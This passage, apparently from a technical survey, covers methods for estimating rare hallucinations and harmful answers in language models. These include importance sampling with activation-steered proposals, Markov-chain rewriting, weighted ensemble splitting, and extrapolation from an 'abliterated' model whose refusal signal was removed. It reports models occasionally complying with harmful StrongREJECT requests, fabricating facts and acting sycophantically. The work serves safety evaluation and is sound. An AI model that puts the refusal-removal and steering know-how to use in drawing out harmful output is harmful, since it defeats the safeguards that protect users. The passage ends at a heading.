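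In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness across seven benchmarks and four models, including GPT-5.4. They usually took ten samples at temperature 1. For 39% to 99% of the questions with hallucinated answers, depending on the benchmark, all the samples formed a single group, so the entropy was zero.

The 99% figure comes from summaries of financial texts and probably overstates how consistent those errors were. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their numerical representations, and two long summaries that differ in one number can look nearly identical by that measure. For GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy scored 49% on these summaries, while a version that kept small differences in similarity scored 75%, so the samples evidently differed in informative ways that were lost in the grouping.

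Rare errors cause the opposite problem, because ten samples will almost always agree on the right answer. In the treaty example, full sampling gives a wrong year 7% of the time, so ten samples have a 52% chance of including at least one wrong year. With an error probability of 10⁻⁴, that chance falls to 0.1%. In the other 99.9% of attempts, the entropy will be zero and the question will look safe.

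Samples are more useful for checking an answer that the model has already given. As with Kalai and colleagues' two-answer remedy, new samples will almost certainly contradict a rare false answer. Standard semantic entropy misses this contradiction if it considers only the new samples, which agree with one another. Pawar and colleagues also tested CoCoA, a method that measures how much the given answer differs from the samples and combines this with the answer's own probability. Such a method could catch a rare error, but it would require generating several extra answers for every question. Like any test for rare errors, it would also need a false-alarm rate far below the 1% to 15% at which Pawar and colleagues compared methods.

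### Variation at temperature 0

The outputs of commercial services can vary enough at temperature 0 to affect test scores. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) cite *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) for accuracy changes of ten per cent or more between repeated runs of the same tests at this setting. They also report that the wording varies more than the final answers, such as the option chosen in a multiple-choice test.

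The main cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a machine keeps only four digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001. A graphics processor splits the sums inside a language model into many parts, and the way it splits them can depend on how many other users' requests it is processing at the same time.

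Joshi and colleagues give an example of a near tie, in which the next word of a recipe is "eggs" with probability 0.500 or "butter" with probability 0.499. If a small rounding change makes "butter" more likely, greedy decoding picks it instead, and everything after it may change. Engineers have tested this explanation by fixing the order in which numbers are added, regardless of the number of requests. Repeated runs then gave identical outputs, though the systems ran more slowly.

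Repeating a question at temperature 0 can reveal an error when the two most likely next tokens are nearly tied, and a long answer has many places where such a tie could occur. It is still a poor way to look for rare errors, because how often the choice switches between those tokens depends partly on the server's workload.

### Whether deterministic tests understate rare risks

Joshi and colleagues argue that testing only one greedy answer per prompt gives an "illusion of robustness". If a prompt's greedy answer is safe but 1% of its sampled answers are harmful, the greedy test measures zero risk, while 16 independent samples have about a 15% chance of including a harmful answer. The argument is correct and applies equally to false answers, provided that the deployed system uses sampling.

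Greedy tests can also overstate the risk, when the greedy answer is wrong but most sampled answers are right. So experiments are needed to determine whether greedy tests understate the average risk across many prompts.

*Stochastic CHAOS* offers little experimental support. Its abstract presents the findings as empirical, but the caption of its main table on harmful answers says the pattern holds "in our simulations", and another caption describes the values for reasoning tasks as simulated. The paper's claim that more of the risk is hidden in more capable models depends on these numbers.

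The comparison also gives sampling more chances to fail. In the table, Llama-3.1-8B's greedy answer is harmful on 6% of prompts, and at least one of its eight sampled answers is harmful on 32%. The average risk of a single sampled answer could therefore be anywhere from 4% to 32%. If it were near 4%, sampling would be safer than greedy decoding for someone who asks once, even though most of the risk, as measured by the paper's index, would come from prompts that greedy testing had missed.

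Angell and colleagues' measurements are much better evidence for the central claim. They show that many harmful requests that get a safe answer under greedy decoding have a small chance of getting a harmful answer under sampling. The calculation also applies to any factual question that has a rare false answer, but these experiments don't establish how common such questions are.

### Which errors extra samples expose

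Extra samples help most with errors that are too rare to be likely in a single answer but common enough to appear in a practical number of samples. An error with a probability of 1% takes about 300 samples to detect with 95% confidence, while one with a probability of 0.01% takes about 30,000.

Asking new questions is a better use of the budget than repeating old ones if errors are persistent, while rewording questions is better if errors depend on context, as in Simhi and colleagues' experiment. Humanity's First Exam combined new wordings with a few repeats.

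A factual version of the 10,000-sample experiment would be expensive but feasible. A tester could choose 300 ordinary questions that a model answers correctly under greedy decoding, then sample 10,000 answers to each at the deployed setting. The 3 million answers would cost about $48,000 at the 1.6 cents per answer that Kalai and colleagues paid.

Short factual answers repeat, so a person could grade each distinct answer once and apply the grade to every copy. This would avoid having an automated grader judge the same correct answer thousands of times, with a chance of a false alarm each time. The results would show how many apparently safe questions get a false answer about once in a thousand or ten thousand samples, which a greedy score can't show.

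## Estimating a rare answer's probability by importance sampling

When errors are rare, estimating their probability by counting them in answers drawn from the model itself (direct sampling) requires many answers. Importance sampling instead draws answers from a different model that makes errors more often (the proposal model), then reweights them to estimate the original model's error probability. This can require hundreds of times fewer answers if the proposal model is well chosen, but a poor choice can give an estimate that looks precise and is far too low.

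### Reweighting answers from another model

Call the model under test the target. Let p(y) be the probability that it gives the answer y to a fixed prompt, and q(y) the probability that the proposal does. With Φ(y) equal to 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise, as before, the per-prompt error probability is

μ = Σ p(y) Φ(y)

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

μ = Σ q(y) × [p(y) / q(y)] × Φ(y)

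This is now an average over answers from the proposal. A tester can therefore draw n answers from the proposal and compute

estimate = (1/n) × Σ [p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ)] × Φ(yᵢ)

The ratio p(y)/q(y) is the answer's importance weight. If the proposal gives a false answer ten times as often as the target does, each copy of that answer counts as a tenth of an error. The estimate equals μ on average, as long as the proposal can produce every false answer that the target can.

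The same model at a higher temperature can serve as the proposal. In the treaty example, the three wrong years have probabilities of 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01 under full sampling at temperature 1. At temperature 2 these rise to about 0.142, 0.101 and 0.071, so the importance weights are 0.28, 0.20 and 0.14. Among 1,000 answers sampled at temperature 2, about 314 contain a wrong year. Their weights add up to about 70, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct 7%.

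The target distribution p includes the decoding settings. If the deployed system uses top-p sampling, p(y) is the probability of answer y after truncation, so any answer containing a removed token has an importance weight of zero.

### The gain from equal weights

Suppose the target errs with probability 0.001 and the proposal with probability 0.2, and the proposal makes every kind of error exactly 200 times as often. Each error then has a weight of 0.001 / 0.2 = 0.005. About 100 of 500 samples from the proposal will be errors, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.005 / 500 = 0.001. If the samples happen to include 109 errors, the estimate is 0.00109.

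When the weights are equal and the proposal errs with probability r, the relative standard error from n samples is √((1 − r) / (rn)). Here r is 0.2 and n is 500, so the relative standard error is √(0.8 / 100), or about 9%. For direct sampling with the same n, r is 0.001 and the relative standard error is about 140%. Five hundred direct samples contain no errors 61% of the time, and direct sampling would need about 125,000 samples to match the 9%.

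Importance sampling helps less when errors are common. If the target errs 20% of the time, a proposal that errs half the time reduces the required sample size only fourfold, even when all errors have equal weights.

In practice the weights vary. Yang and colleagues split the relative variance of the estimate into two parts:

relative variance = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

D measures how far the proposal's mix of errors departs from the target's, and it is zero when all errors have the same weight. A good proposal must therefore produce errors often and in roughly the target's proportions. The ideal proposal would give only false answers, in exactly those proportions. Every answer would then have a weight of μ, so a single sample would give μ exactly, but building this proposal requires already knowing μ.

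### Building a proposal that hallucinates

Angell and colleagues presented a practical approximation at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They start with the target itself and alter its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next. For hallucinations, they follow a procedure from earlier research on "persona vectors":

1. Sample answers from the target under two kinds of instruction, one that encourages it to make things up and one that only asks it to be helpful.
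2. Have a judge score each answer for hallucination and for coherence. Keep the coherent answers that hallucinate from the first group and the coherent answers that don't from the second.
3. At each layer, average the activations over the answers in each group. Subtract the second group's average from the first's to get a steering vector.
4. While the model writes a new answer, multiply the vector by a strength λ and add it to the activations at a chosen layer.

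Raising λ produces more hallucinations but also moves the model's token probabilities further from the target's, which makes the importance weights more uneven. Angell and colleagues use two adjustments to limit this.

One adjustment mixes the two models' probabilities at every token, giving the target a share α and the steered model the rest. The proposal can then produce any token that the target can, and no token's ratio can exceed 1/α. But the ratios multiply across tokens, so at α = 0.5 the weight of a 20-token answer could reach 2²⁰, or about a million. Choosing one of the two models with equal probability for each whole answer, and calculating q(y) as the average of the probabilities they give that answer, would cap the weight at 2 for any length.

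The other adjustment is to switch back to sampling from the target after a set number of tokens, so that later tokens leave the weight unchanged. This should work well if an answer's first few words largely determine whether the model will invent something. An answer that opens by describing a non-existent animal as a species will probably go on to invent its habits, whichever model writes the rest.

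That leaves four settings to choose: the layer, λ, α and the switching point. The researchers use the cross-entropy method, which looks for the settings that make the target's own errors most probable. They first draw k answers from proposals with randomly chosen settings, then score each candidate φ by

score(φ) = (1/k) × Σ w(yᵢ) × Φ(yᵢ) × ln q_φ(yᵢ)

Here w(yᵢ) is the importance weight of answer yᵢ relative to the random pool, and q_φ is the proposal with settings φ. An error counts more if the target is more likely to make it. Another candidate proposal can be scored without generating new answers, by calculating how probable the existing answers would be under its settings. To save work, the settings are tuned on a subset of the prompts and the same proposal is used for every prompt, although it may suit some prompts better than others.

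### The test on hallucinations

Angell and colleagues tested this approach on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 20 prompts designed to encourage hallucination and 20 designed to encourage sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). One hallucination prompt asked about the mating habits of the Pacific Tree Octopus, an animal that doesn't exist. In one sample, Llama-3.1-8B replied that it could find no information. In another, it described the octopus as a real species and gave it a Latin name.

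The judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, scored each answer from 0 to 100 on the trait and, separately, on coherence. An answer counted as an error only if both scores were at least 50. Strong steering can make a model write nonsense, and the coherence threshold kept such answers from inflating the count. The judge received the question and the answer but no reference answer, so it had to rely on its own knowledge to recognise a fabrication.

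The researchers drew 10,000 direct samples for each prompt as a reference, then compared smaller importance-sampling and direct-sampling tests with it. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, for both models and both traits. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination on these prompts. That fits the formula for equal weights, which gives the largest gains when the target rarely errs.

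This is encouraging evidence that the method can estimate hallucination rates, but it doesn't show that the method works for rare hallucinations. The hallucinations tested were fairly common, and the researchers chose leading prompts because an ordinary prompt would have produced too few errors to check. Even 10,000 samples give an imprecise reference estimate for rare errors. An estimate of 0.001 rests on ten false answers, so the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.0005 to 0.0018.

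The paper's claim that 500 samples can estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ comes from its experiments on harmful requests. At that probability, 10,000 direct samples often contain no errors. The comparison in those experiments left out every prompt with a reference estimate of zero, so the reference estimates for the remaining prompts will tend to be too high.

The researchers built the proposal's steering vector from answers in which the model made things up on instruction. The vector may well encourage inventions about fictional animals without doing much to raise the probability of errors about ordinary facts, such as the wrong year for a treaty the model knows. The experiment did not test occasional errors of that kind.

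### When the proposal misses a kind of error

Suppose the target gives the wrong treaty year with probability 0.001, split between "1848" (0.0009) and "1850" (0.0001). The table compares direct sampling with two proposals, each using 500 samples.

| Answers drawn from | Chance of "1848" | Chance of "1850" | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target | 0.0009 | 0.0001 | 141% |
| Proposal A | 0.19 | 0.00001 | 142% |
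| Proposal B | 0.10 | 0.02 | 12% |

Proposal A gives wrong answers more often than B, but its standard error is no better than that of direct sampling because A produces "1850" less often than the target does. In 99.5% of tests, A never produces "1850", and the estimate is about 0.0009, or 10% too low. In the remaining 0.5%, a single "1850" with a weight of 10 raises the estimate to about 0.021, or 21 times the true value.

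A tester who only needs the right order of magnitude might accept A, but if the target's two probabilities were swapped, A would usually give an estimate of 0.0001, a tenth of the true value. The tester couldn't detect this underestimate from the sample, which would contain about 95 errors, all "1848" and all with the same weight.

Testers often check their weights with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where the sums run over the errors found. When all the weights are equal, this is the number of errors. Proposal A would usually score 95 out of 95. Yang and colleagues use this measure to tune their own proposals but warn that it doesn't guarantee that a proposal covers errors nobody has seen.

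The cross-entropy method can fail in the same way. With perfect information, it would choose B, because A makes one of the target's errors extremely unlikely. But if the initial pool of answers doesn't contain "1850", the score depends only on "1848" and the search picks A.

An extremely low estimate therefore needs independent evidence. For one harmful request, Angell and colleagues report an estimated probability of 5 × 10⁻¹² for the model Phi-4. The estimate may be right, but a tester could get a similar number if the proposal rarely sampled the target's most likely way of producing a harmful answer. A tester can't distinguish these cases with ten thousand direct samples unless the true probability is at least around 10⁻⁴.

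### How many samples are enough

The standard error describes proposal A poorly because one unlikely outcome dominates it. In other applications, the standard error can be infinite. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that measures based on the logarithm of the weights are less sensitive to a few huge values.

One such measure gives a rule for the sample size. Divide an error's importance weight by μ and call the result s(y). Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that the number of samples needed is roughly

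exp(average of ln s(y) over the target's errors)

The average in the exponent is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target's errors and the proposal, which the cross-entropy method tries to minimise. In the equal-weight example, s(y) is 0.005 / 0.001 = 5 for every error, so the threshold is 5 samples. For direct sampling, the threshold is 1/μ, or 1,000 samples. Estimates start to become usable at these thresholds, but a precise estimate takes many more samples.

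For proposal A the threshold is only about 10, because "1850" makes up a tenth of the target's errors. The full theorem adds a margin for variation in ln s(y), which is large here. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces this margin with an exact condition. In the limit, an estimate converges to the true value if and only if s(y)/n becomes negligible for nearly all of the target's errors. Under proposal A, s(y) is about 5 for "1848" but 10,000 for "1850", so counting both would take far more than 10,000 samples.

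Beh and colleagues also prove a result that supports the cross-entropy method's goal. If a proposal is closer to the target's errors than the target itself is, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it must err at least as often as the target. But calculating the divergence or checking the exact condition requires knowing which errors the target makes, and a tester who knew that would have little need for importance sampling.

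### Long answers

The importance weight of an answer is a product of token ratios:

p(y)/q(y) = [p(token 1)/q(token 1)] × [p(token 2)/q(token 2)] × …

Small differences between the models therefore compound. Suppose the ratios at different tokens are independent and typically differ from 1 by about 10%, so that the average squared ratio is 1.01. Over L tokens, the average squared weight is then 1.01 to the power L, which is 2.7 for 100 tokens, 145 for 500 and about 21,000 for 1,000. The number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to the average squared weight.

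Answers of that length are realistic. The sycophancy example in *LMTailRisk*, the code repository that GitHub user rangell published for Angell and colleagues' method, allows up to 1,000 new tokens. Switching back to the target early keeps the importance weights under control, but it can't help much with an error whose cause comes late in the answer, such as a wrong date in the final paragraph of a biography.

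Importance sampling is harder for models that reason before answering. A chain of reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, so the proposal would have to follow the target very closely or switch back to it early. Angell and colleagues point out that the same formula covers these models if the weight includes the reasoning as well as the final answer, but they tested only models that don't reason first.

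Experiments by Yang and colleagues show how much the choice of proposal matters for longer texts. They estimated the probability that GPT-2 Small would write a particular token within the next 50 tokens, choosing tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. One proposal, similar but not identical to Angell and colleagues' method, added a steering vector at every layer and tuned it by rewarding promising samples. It gave no measurable gain over direct sampling.

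Their own method, Iterative Unalignment, changes the model's parameters instead. It trains the proposal to favour the event while penalising departures from the target's token probabilities. In the same test, it needed about 1,100 samples to bring 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with about 92 million for direct sampling. The events tested were occurrences of particular tokens, not hallucinations, and the training relied on the probability of the chosen token, which is closely tied to the event. A tester who doesn't know which falsehood to look for has no equally simple signal for "says something false".

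When the tester has a particular false answer in mind, importance sampling may be unnecessary. For each ordinary sample, the tester can add up the probabilities the model assigned to the suspect token at each step until the token appears. On average, this sum is exactly the probability that the token appears at all. Yang and colleagues used this method to get reference values for probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. It would suit a list of plausible wrong years, though it would also count sentences that reject a wrong year, such as "not 1848, as some claim".

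### An independent test, and a change of definition

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) tested Angell and colleagues' method on toxic text from a small story-writing model. For one prompt, they estimated the probability of a toxic story at 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ from about a million direct samples. They then made 40 importance-sampling estimates, each with a budget of 14,336 samples.

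About 45% of the stories sampled from the proposal were toxic, and only 11% of the estimates were zero, whereas direct sampling with the same budget would give zero 84% of the time. The average estimate, 1.67 × 10⁻⁵, was reasonable given that the reference was based on only about 13 toxic stories. But even though the proposal often produced toxic stories, the estimates were still unstable. Their standard deviation was 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, larger than the 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ expected from direct sampling.

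For another prompt, Liu and colleagues kept the same stories but lowered the threshold at which a story counted as toxic. The average estimate was about 3% above the reference under the original definition and 58% below it under the broadest one. They had built the proposal to produce severely toxic stories, so it seldom produced the milder ones that the broader definition added.

Hallucination tests can have the same problem because researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. If a tester builds a proposal to produce confident fabrications and later decides to count hedged guesses too, the old samples may contain too few hedged guesses. Re-grading those samples could give an estimate that is much too low, so the tester would need to build a new proposal.

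Liu and colleagues were comparing the method with one of their own, and may not have tuned it as well as its inventors did. In two of the three categories of harmful request they report for Llama-3.1-8B, their version of the proposal gave harmful answers less often than the target did. Their results show that the method can fail, but are weaker evidence of how often it fails when experts use it.

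### Cost and access

A saving in samples isn't always a saving in computing time, because building the proposal also has a cost. For events that required three words to appear in a given order, Yang and colleagues compared the total computing cost with and without training:

| Probability of the event | Direct samples needed | Samples needed after training | Total cost of direct sampling relative to theirs |
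|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02 |
| 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 28,999 | 256 | 0.4 |
| 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 |
| 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |

At a probability of about 10⁻⁴, direct sampling used less than half as much compute as importance sampling, even though it needed over a hundred times as many samples. Steering vectors take less compute to build than a retrained model, and a tester can reuse them across many prompts, so they may save compute at higher error probabilities. Importance sampling also saves more when judging each answer takes a lot of compute.

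Importance sampling doesn't remove judges' false alarms, and it can make their effect on the estimate more erratic. In the equal-weight example, a correct answer has an average weight of 0.999 / 0.8, or about 1.25, so wrongly flagging one correct answer adds about as much to the estimate as 250 real errors.

Access is a harder limit, because adding a steering vector requires the model's parameters, which developers of closed models don't release. Angell and colleagues suggest looking for proposals that need only token probabilities and the ability to supply the start of an answer. For instance, a misleading prompt could serve as the proposal, but the tester would have to calculate how probable each resulting answer is under the original prompt. An outside tester who receives only text can't do this and has to rely on direct sampling, though the model's developer can use importance sampling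 before release.

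## Finding rare outputs with Markov chains and by splitting partial answers

Importance sampling needs a proposal model that errs more often than the model under test, and building one takes work. Markov chains and splitting don't need a proposal model, because the original model writes every token. The Markov chain method repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and tends to keep changes that make it more extreme. Splitting generates many answers in parallel and copies the partial answers that seem closest to the rare event. Both methods need a score that rises as an answer approaches the event, and such a score is seldom available for factual errors. The studies behind these methods measured hard-to-read stories, toxic stories and harmful answers, so their figures are not hallucination rates.

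### Rewriting one answer many times

Dorman and colleagues adapted transition path sampling, which physicists developed to study rare events in moving systems. It starts from a score φ(y) for each answer y, such as how hard the text is to read. An exponential factor then favours answers with extreme scores:

p_β(y) = p(y) × exp(βφ(y)) / Z(β)

Here p(y) is the model's own probability for the answer, and β (−λ in the paper) is the strength of the bias. A positive β favours high scores, a negative β favours low ones, and β = 0 gives the original model. Z(β), the average of exp(βφ(y)) over the model's ordinary answers, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

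Suppose answers score 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.0099 and 0.0001. At β = 4.6, each extra point multiplies an answer's probability by about 100. The three products are about 0.99, 0.99 and 1.0, and their sum, Z, is about 2.98. After dividing by Z, the probability of an answer that scores 2 is about one in three, up from one in 10,000.

Nobody can sample from this new distribution directly, because the score is known only once the answer is complete. A Markov chain gets around the problem. This is a sequence in which each item depends only on the one before it, and here each item is a whole answer:

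1. Sample an answer from the model and score it.
2. Cut the answer at a random position, discard everything after the cut, and have the model write a new ending.
3. Score the new answer. Accept it with probability min(1, exp(β × (new score − old score))). If the new answer fails, keep the old one and count it again.
4. Repeat from step 2.

At β = 4.6, the chain always accepts a rise from 1 to 2 and accepts a fall from 2 to 1 only 1% of the time. The rule doesn't include the new text's probability because the model already proposes endings in proportion to their probabilities, so those terms cancel. If answers vary in length, the exponential must also be multiplied by the old length divided by the new length.

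If the chain runs long enough, it visits each answer in proportion to p_β(y). But consecutive answers share an opening, so a million steps provide less information than a million independent samples.

### Getting back to the original probabilities

A strongly biased chain produces many extreme answers but doesn't show how rare they are. To find out, the tester runs chains at several strengths β₁, β₂, …, pools all N answers, and gives each one the weight

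w(y) = 1 / Σₖ [aₖ × exp(βₖφ(y)) / Z(βₖ)]

where aₖ is the share of the pool that came from strength βₖ. This is an importance weight, with the whole pool acting as the proposal. The model's probability p(y) has cancelled here too, so the tester needs only the scores. The estimated probability of an event is

(1/N) × Σ w(yᵢ) Φ(yᵢ)

with Φ marking the event, as before.

In the example, suppose half the pool comes from ordinary sampling and half from a chain at β = 4.6. About 16.8% of the pooled answers score 2, and each has a weight of 1 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 10,000 / 2.98), or about 0.0006. Multiplying that share by the weight gives 0.0001, the correct probability of a score of 2.

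The Z values are unknown at the start, but the same pool supplies them:

Z(βₖ) = (1/N) × Σ w(yᵢ) exp(βₖφ(yᵢ))

Each Z depends on the weights, which depend on every Z, so software starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until the values settle, with Z(0) fixed at 1. Neighbouring strengths must produce some answers with similar scores, otherwise the pooled answers can't link their Z values. Dorman and colleagues treat an overlap of 3% as the minimum.

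### The test on children's stories

The model in the main test was TinyStories-8M, which has about 8 million parameters and writes simple children's stories. Dorman and colleagues gave it the opening of one story, about a rhinoceros in a big forest, and had it write 100 tokens at temperature 1. They ran the whole procedure twice, with two different scores. One was the log-probability of the text. The other was a readability index, which estimates the age a reader needs to be:

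index = 4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43

A score of 14 corresponds to a university student, so a high score is a kind of failure in a model built to write for small children. The researchers capped the index at 15, partly because the chains were getting stuck on a few texts with extremely high scores.

For each score, they used ten strengths in each direction and raised the strength in stages, so that each stage began from answers that were already fairly extreme. They discarded the first 10% of each stage, ran several chains in parallel, and dropped any strength at which the chains disagreed too much. The chains produced about 8 million stories. A rewrite replaces only half a story on average, so this took about 4 × 10⁸ tokens, roughly as many as the 4.2 million direct samples they used for comparison took.

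With the same budget, the chains could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could. Direct sampling found hardly any stories outside the readability range of the training data, while the chains found stories well beyond it. The chains' confidence intervals in the tails were also much narrower relative to the estimates.

Estimates for the far tails are still rough. When the researchers doubled the number of steps, some of these estimates changed by nearly 100%, so they think only the order of magnitude is likely to be right. Direct sampling can't check the estimates because it found no outputs that far out. On four other prompts, the chains nearly always reached further into the tails than direct sampling did, but they did not on one tail of one prompt.

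### Rare text made of likely tokens

Some of the hardest stories to read were highly repetitive. In one, the rhinoceros has a friend called "Trurururu", and the syllable "ru" soon repeats more than fifty times, which the readability index counts as a very long word. The model gave such text a high probability, although no person would write it and nothing like it appears in the training stories.

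A repetitive story can be far more probable than any single ordinary story and still be rare, because there are so many ordinary stories that together they take up nearly all the probability. Suppose each token of an ordinary 100-token story has a probability of 0.2. The whole story then has a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁰. A repetitive story might have 20 tokens at 0.2 and then 80 repeated tokens at 0.95, which gives it a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶.

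A search for improbable text can therefore miss a rare kind of false answer, in which every token is likely after one unlikely choice. For example, a model may pick the wrong treaty year and then write a fluent paragraph around it. Dorman and colleagues also suggest using repetition, such as the repeated syllables, as an early warning of unreadable text, because counting repeated tokens takes little compute and works while the model is still writing.

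At high strengths, chains also got stuck on these repetitive texts, because nearly any rewrite lowered the score. Swapping answers between chains of different strengths might free the stuck chains, but the researchers left that for later work.

The chain also changes an answer's opening too rarely. In a 100-token answer, only about one cut in ten falls within the first ten tokens. Such a cut discards most of what made the answer extreme, so the chain usually rejects the result. This would matter for any error determined by the first few words, such as treating an imaginary animal as real.

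One advantage over importance sampling is that this version needs only completions and scores, not parameters or token probabilities. An outside tester could use it on a closed model if the service lets users supply the start of an answer for the model to continue.

### Copying promising partial answers

Weighted ensemble sampling, which Liu and colleagues brought to language models from molecular simulation, selects among partial answers. It starts N answers, each with a weight of 1/N. At set checkpoints, it sorts the partial answers into groups that seem to have similar chances of ending in the rare event, then continues about the same number of answers from each occupied group.

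Suppose a group's members have a total weight of W and the group gets n places. The algorithm fills each place by drawing a member at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and gives the copy a weight of W/n. A group that had fewer than n members grows and one that had more shrinks, but each group's total weight stays the same. At the end, the estimated probability is the total weight of the answers in which the event occurred.

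In an invented example, a user asks about a chemist who shares a name with a novelist. The model sometimes mixes them up in three stages. It calls the chemist a writer (probability 0.1), then names one of the novelist's books (0.1 if it has made the first mistake), then awards the chemist the novelist's literary prize (0.1 if it has made the first two). The false prize therefore has a probability of 0.001. Suppose the tester runs 100 answers, pauses after the first and second stages, and gives 50 places to the answers that contain the mix-up so far and 50 to all the others. If each stage goes exactly as expected, the result is:

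| Stage | Answers that make the next mistake | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the chemist a writer | 10 of 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Names a novel | 5 of 50 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Awards the prize | 5 of 50 | 0.0002 | 0.001 |

At the first pause, 10 answers with a total weight of 0.1 become 50 answers with a weight of 0.002 each. The other 90 are reduced to 50, each with a weight of 0.018. At the second pause, the 5 answers that name a novel become 50, each with a weight of 0.0002. Five of these go on to claim that the prize was awarded, and their total weight is 0.001.

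Real runs would vary around these numbers, with a relative standard error of about 72%. Direct sampling would need about 1,900 answers to match that error. A direct sample of only 100 answers would contain no false prize 90% of the time, compared with about 1% for the ensemble.

The example is favorable because its groups match the path to the error perfectly. Bad groups make single runs less reliable, but they don't bias the estimate. Liu and colleagues prove that the average over infinitely many runs is correct for any grouping that uses only what the run has produced so far.

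### Results on toxic stories

Liu and colleagues first tested the method on 20-token continuations from TinyStories-33M, a larger relative of the model above, pausing generation every four tokens. A classifier scored the toxicity of each text. Early in a story, this score predicts the ending poorly because a few harmless words can lead almost anywhere. They therefore first grouped partial stories by the model's hidden states (activations), then switched to the toxicity score after 8 or 12 tokens.

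The table compares different groupings on one of the four prompts tested. Direct sampling gave a reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ for this prompt. Each run produced 14,336 stories. The last row was calculated.

| Grouping | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Runs that gave zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, then toxicity score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3% |
| Toxicity score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 6% |
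| Random groups | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 91% |
| None (direct sampling) | 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 84% |

Hidden states clearly helped. With them, the method almost always found toxic stories and was as precise as direct sampling with about twice as many samples. But the spread of estimates between runs was still larger than the probability itself, so a single estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. Grouping by toxicity alone found toxic stories nearly as reliably but was less precise than direct sampling.

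Much of the close match in the first row is due to luck and selection. With that much spread, an average over 40 runs has a standard error of about 25%, and the reference value, which is based on about 13 toxic stories, is no more precise. The paper reports results for 32 ways of using the model's internal signals on each prompt and highlights three whose averages came within about 25% of the reference. On another prompt, the 32 averages ranged from 94% too low to 209% too high.

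On that other prompt, grouping by toxicity alone gave estimates that averaged 88% below the reference. The paper still reports a 24-fold gain over direct sampling, because the gain depends only on the spread between runs, which can be small even when the estimates are wrong. Most runs had missed the main routes to a toxic story, so they gave similar figures that were far too low. Even an estimator that is correct on average over endless runs can be wrong in nearly all of the first 40.

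The classifier's score can be wrong. One run that the paper illustrates ends with a stubborn donkey that wants to put its head out of a hole and kick it, and the classifier scored this well above the threshold for a toxic story. Copying the highest-scoring partial answers will also copy those the classifier wrongly scores high, so a tester should read some of the final answers before trusting the estimate.

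### Results on harmful requests

The second test used 12 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, six for Llama-3.1-8B and six for Qwen2.5-7B, with answers of 256 tokens. This time Liu and colleagues fixed the grouping in advance, based on what had worked for the stories, which makes this the fairer test. Each run used 1,024 answers, and the reference probabilities, from 10,000 direct samples, were between 0.17% and 3.8%. The averages over five runs were 6.5% to 35% away from the reference. That was closer than their version of importance sampling came on any of the 12 requests, and on Llama it took about 90 minutes, compared with 176 for importance sampling.

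Direct sampling is harder to beat at these probabilities. The ensemble's estimates varied less than estimates from 1,024 direct samples would on all six requests with a reference value below 1%. This was true for only one of the six requests above 1%. Five runs are too few to measure the spread well, but the pattern makes sense because splitting helps little when direct samples already contain dozens of harmful answers.

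The method would also suit hallucination research because testers can change the definition of the event after a run. All the text comes from the original model, so they can count the same weighted answers again under the new definition. When Liu and colleagues broadened the definition of a toxic story, a change that had caused a 58% error in importance sampling, one of the highlighted settings stayed within 4% of the reference throughout. Researchers who later decided to count hedged guesses as hallucinations could re-grade an old run in the same way, though the estimate might be noisy.

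### Extrapolating from a less safe model

A third approach does use a second model but doesn't reweight its answers. Pernice and Aranguri mixed the raw token scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of an "abliterated" version, from which someone had removed the internal signal that leads to refusals:

mixed score = α × (original score) + (1 − α) × (abliterated score)

The mixture often complies with harmful requests at α = 0 and is identical to the original model at α = 1. Once the compliance rate was below 50%, its logarithm fell roughly in a straight line as α rose. A tester can therefore measure the rate where it is high and extend the line to α = 1 to estimate the original model's rate. For example, if the rate is 10% at α = 0.5 and 1% at α = 0.7, the estimate is about 0.03%.

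The test took requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100 and tried to identify those it would comply with at least once in 100,000 samples. Extrapolation did this as well as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer samples. But ranking prompts by risk is easier than estimating each probability accurately, and Pernice and Aranguri warn that they have only observed the straight line and that it may not hold elsewhere. To use this method for factual errors, a tester would first need a version of the model that gets the same facts wrong more often, and it isn't clear that removing refusals would produce one.

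### Why false facts need a graded score

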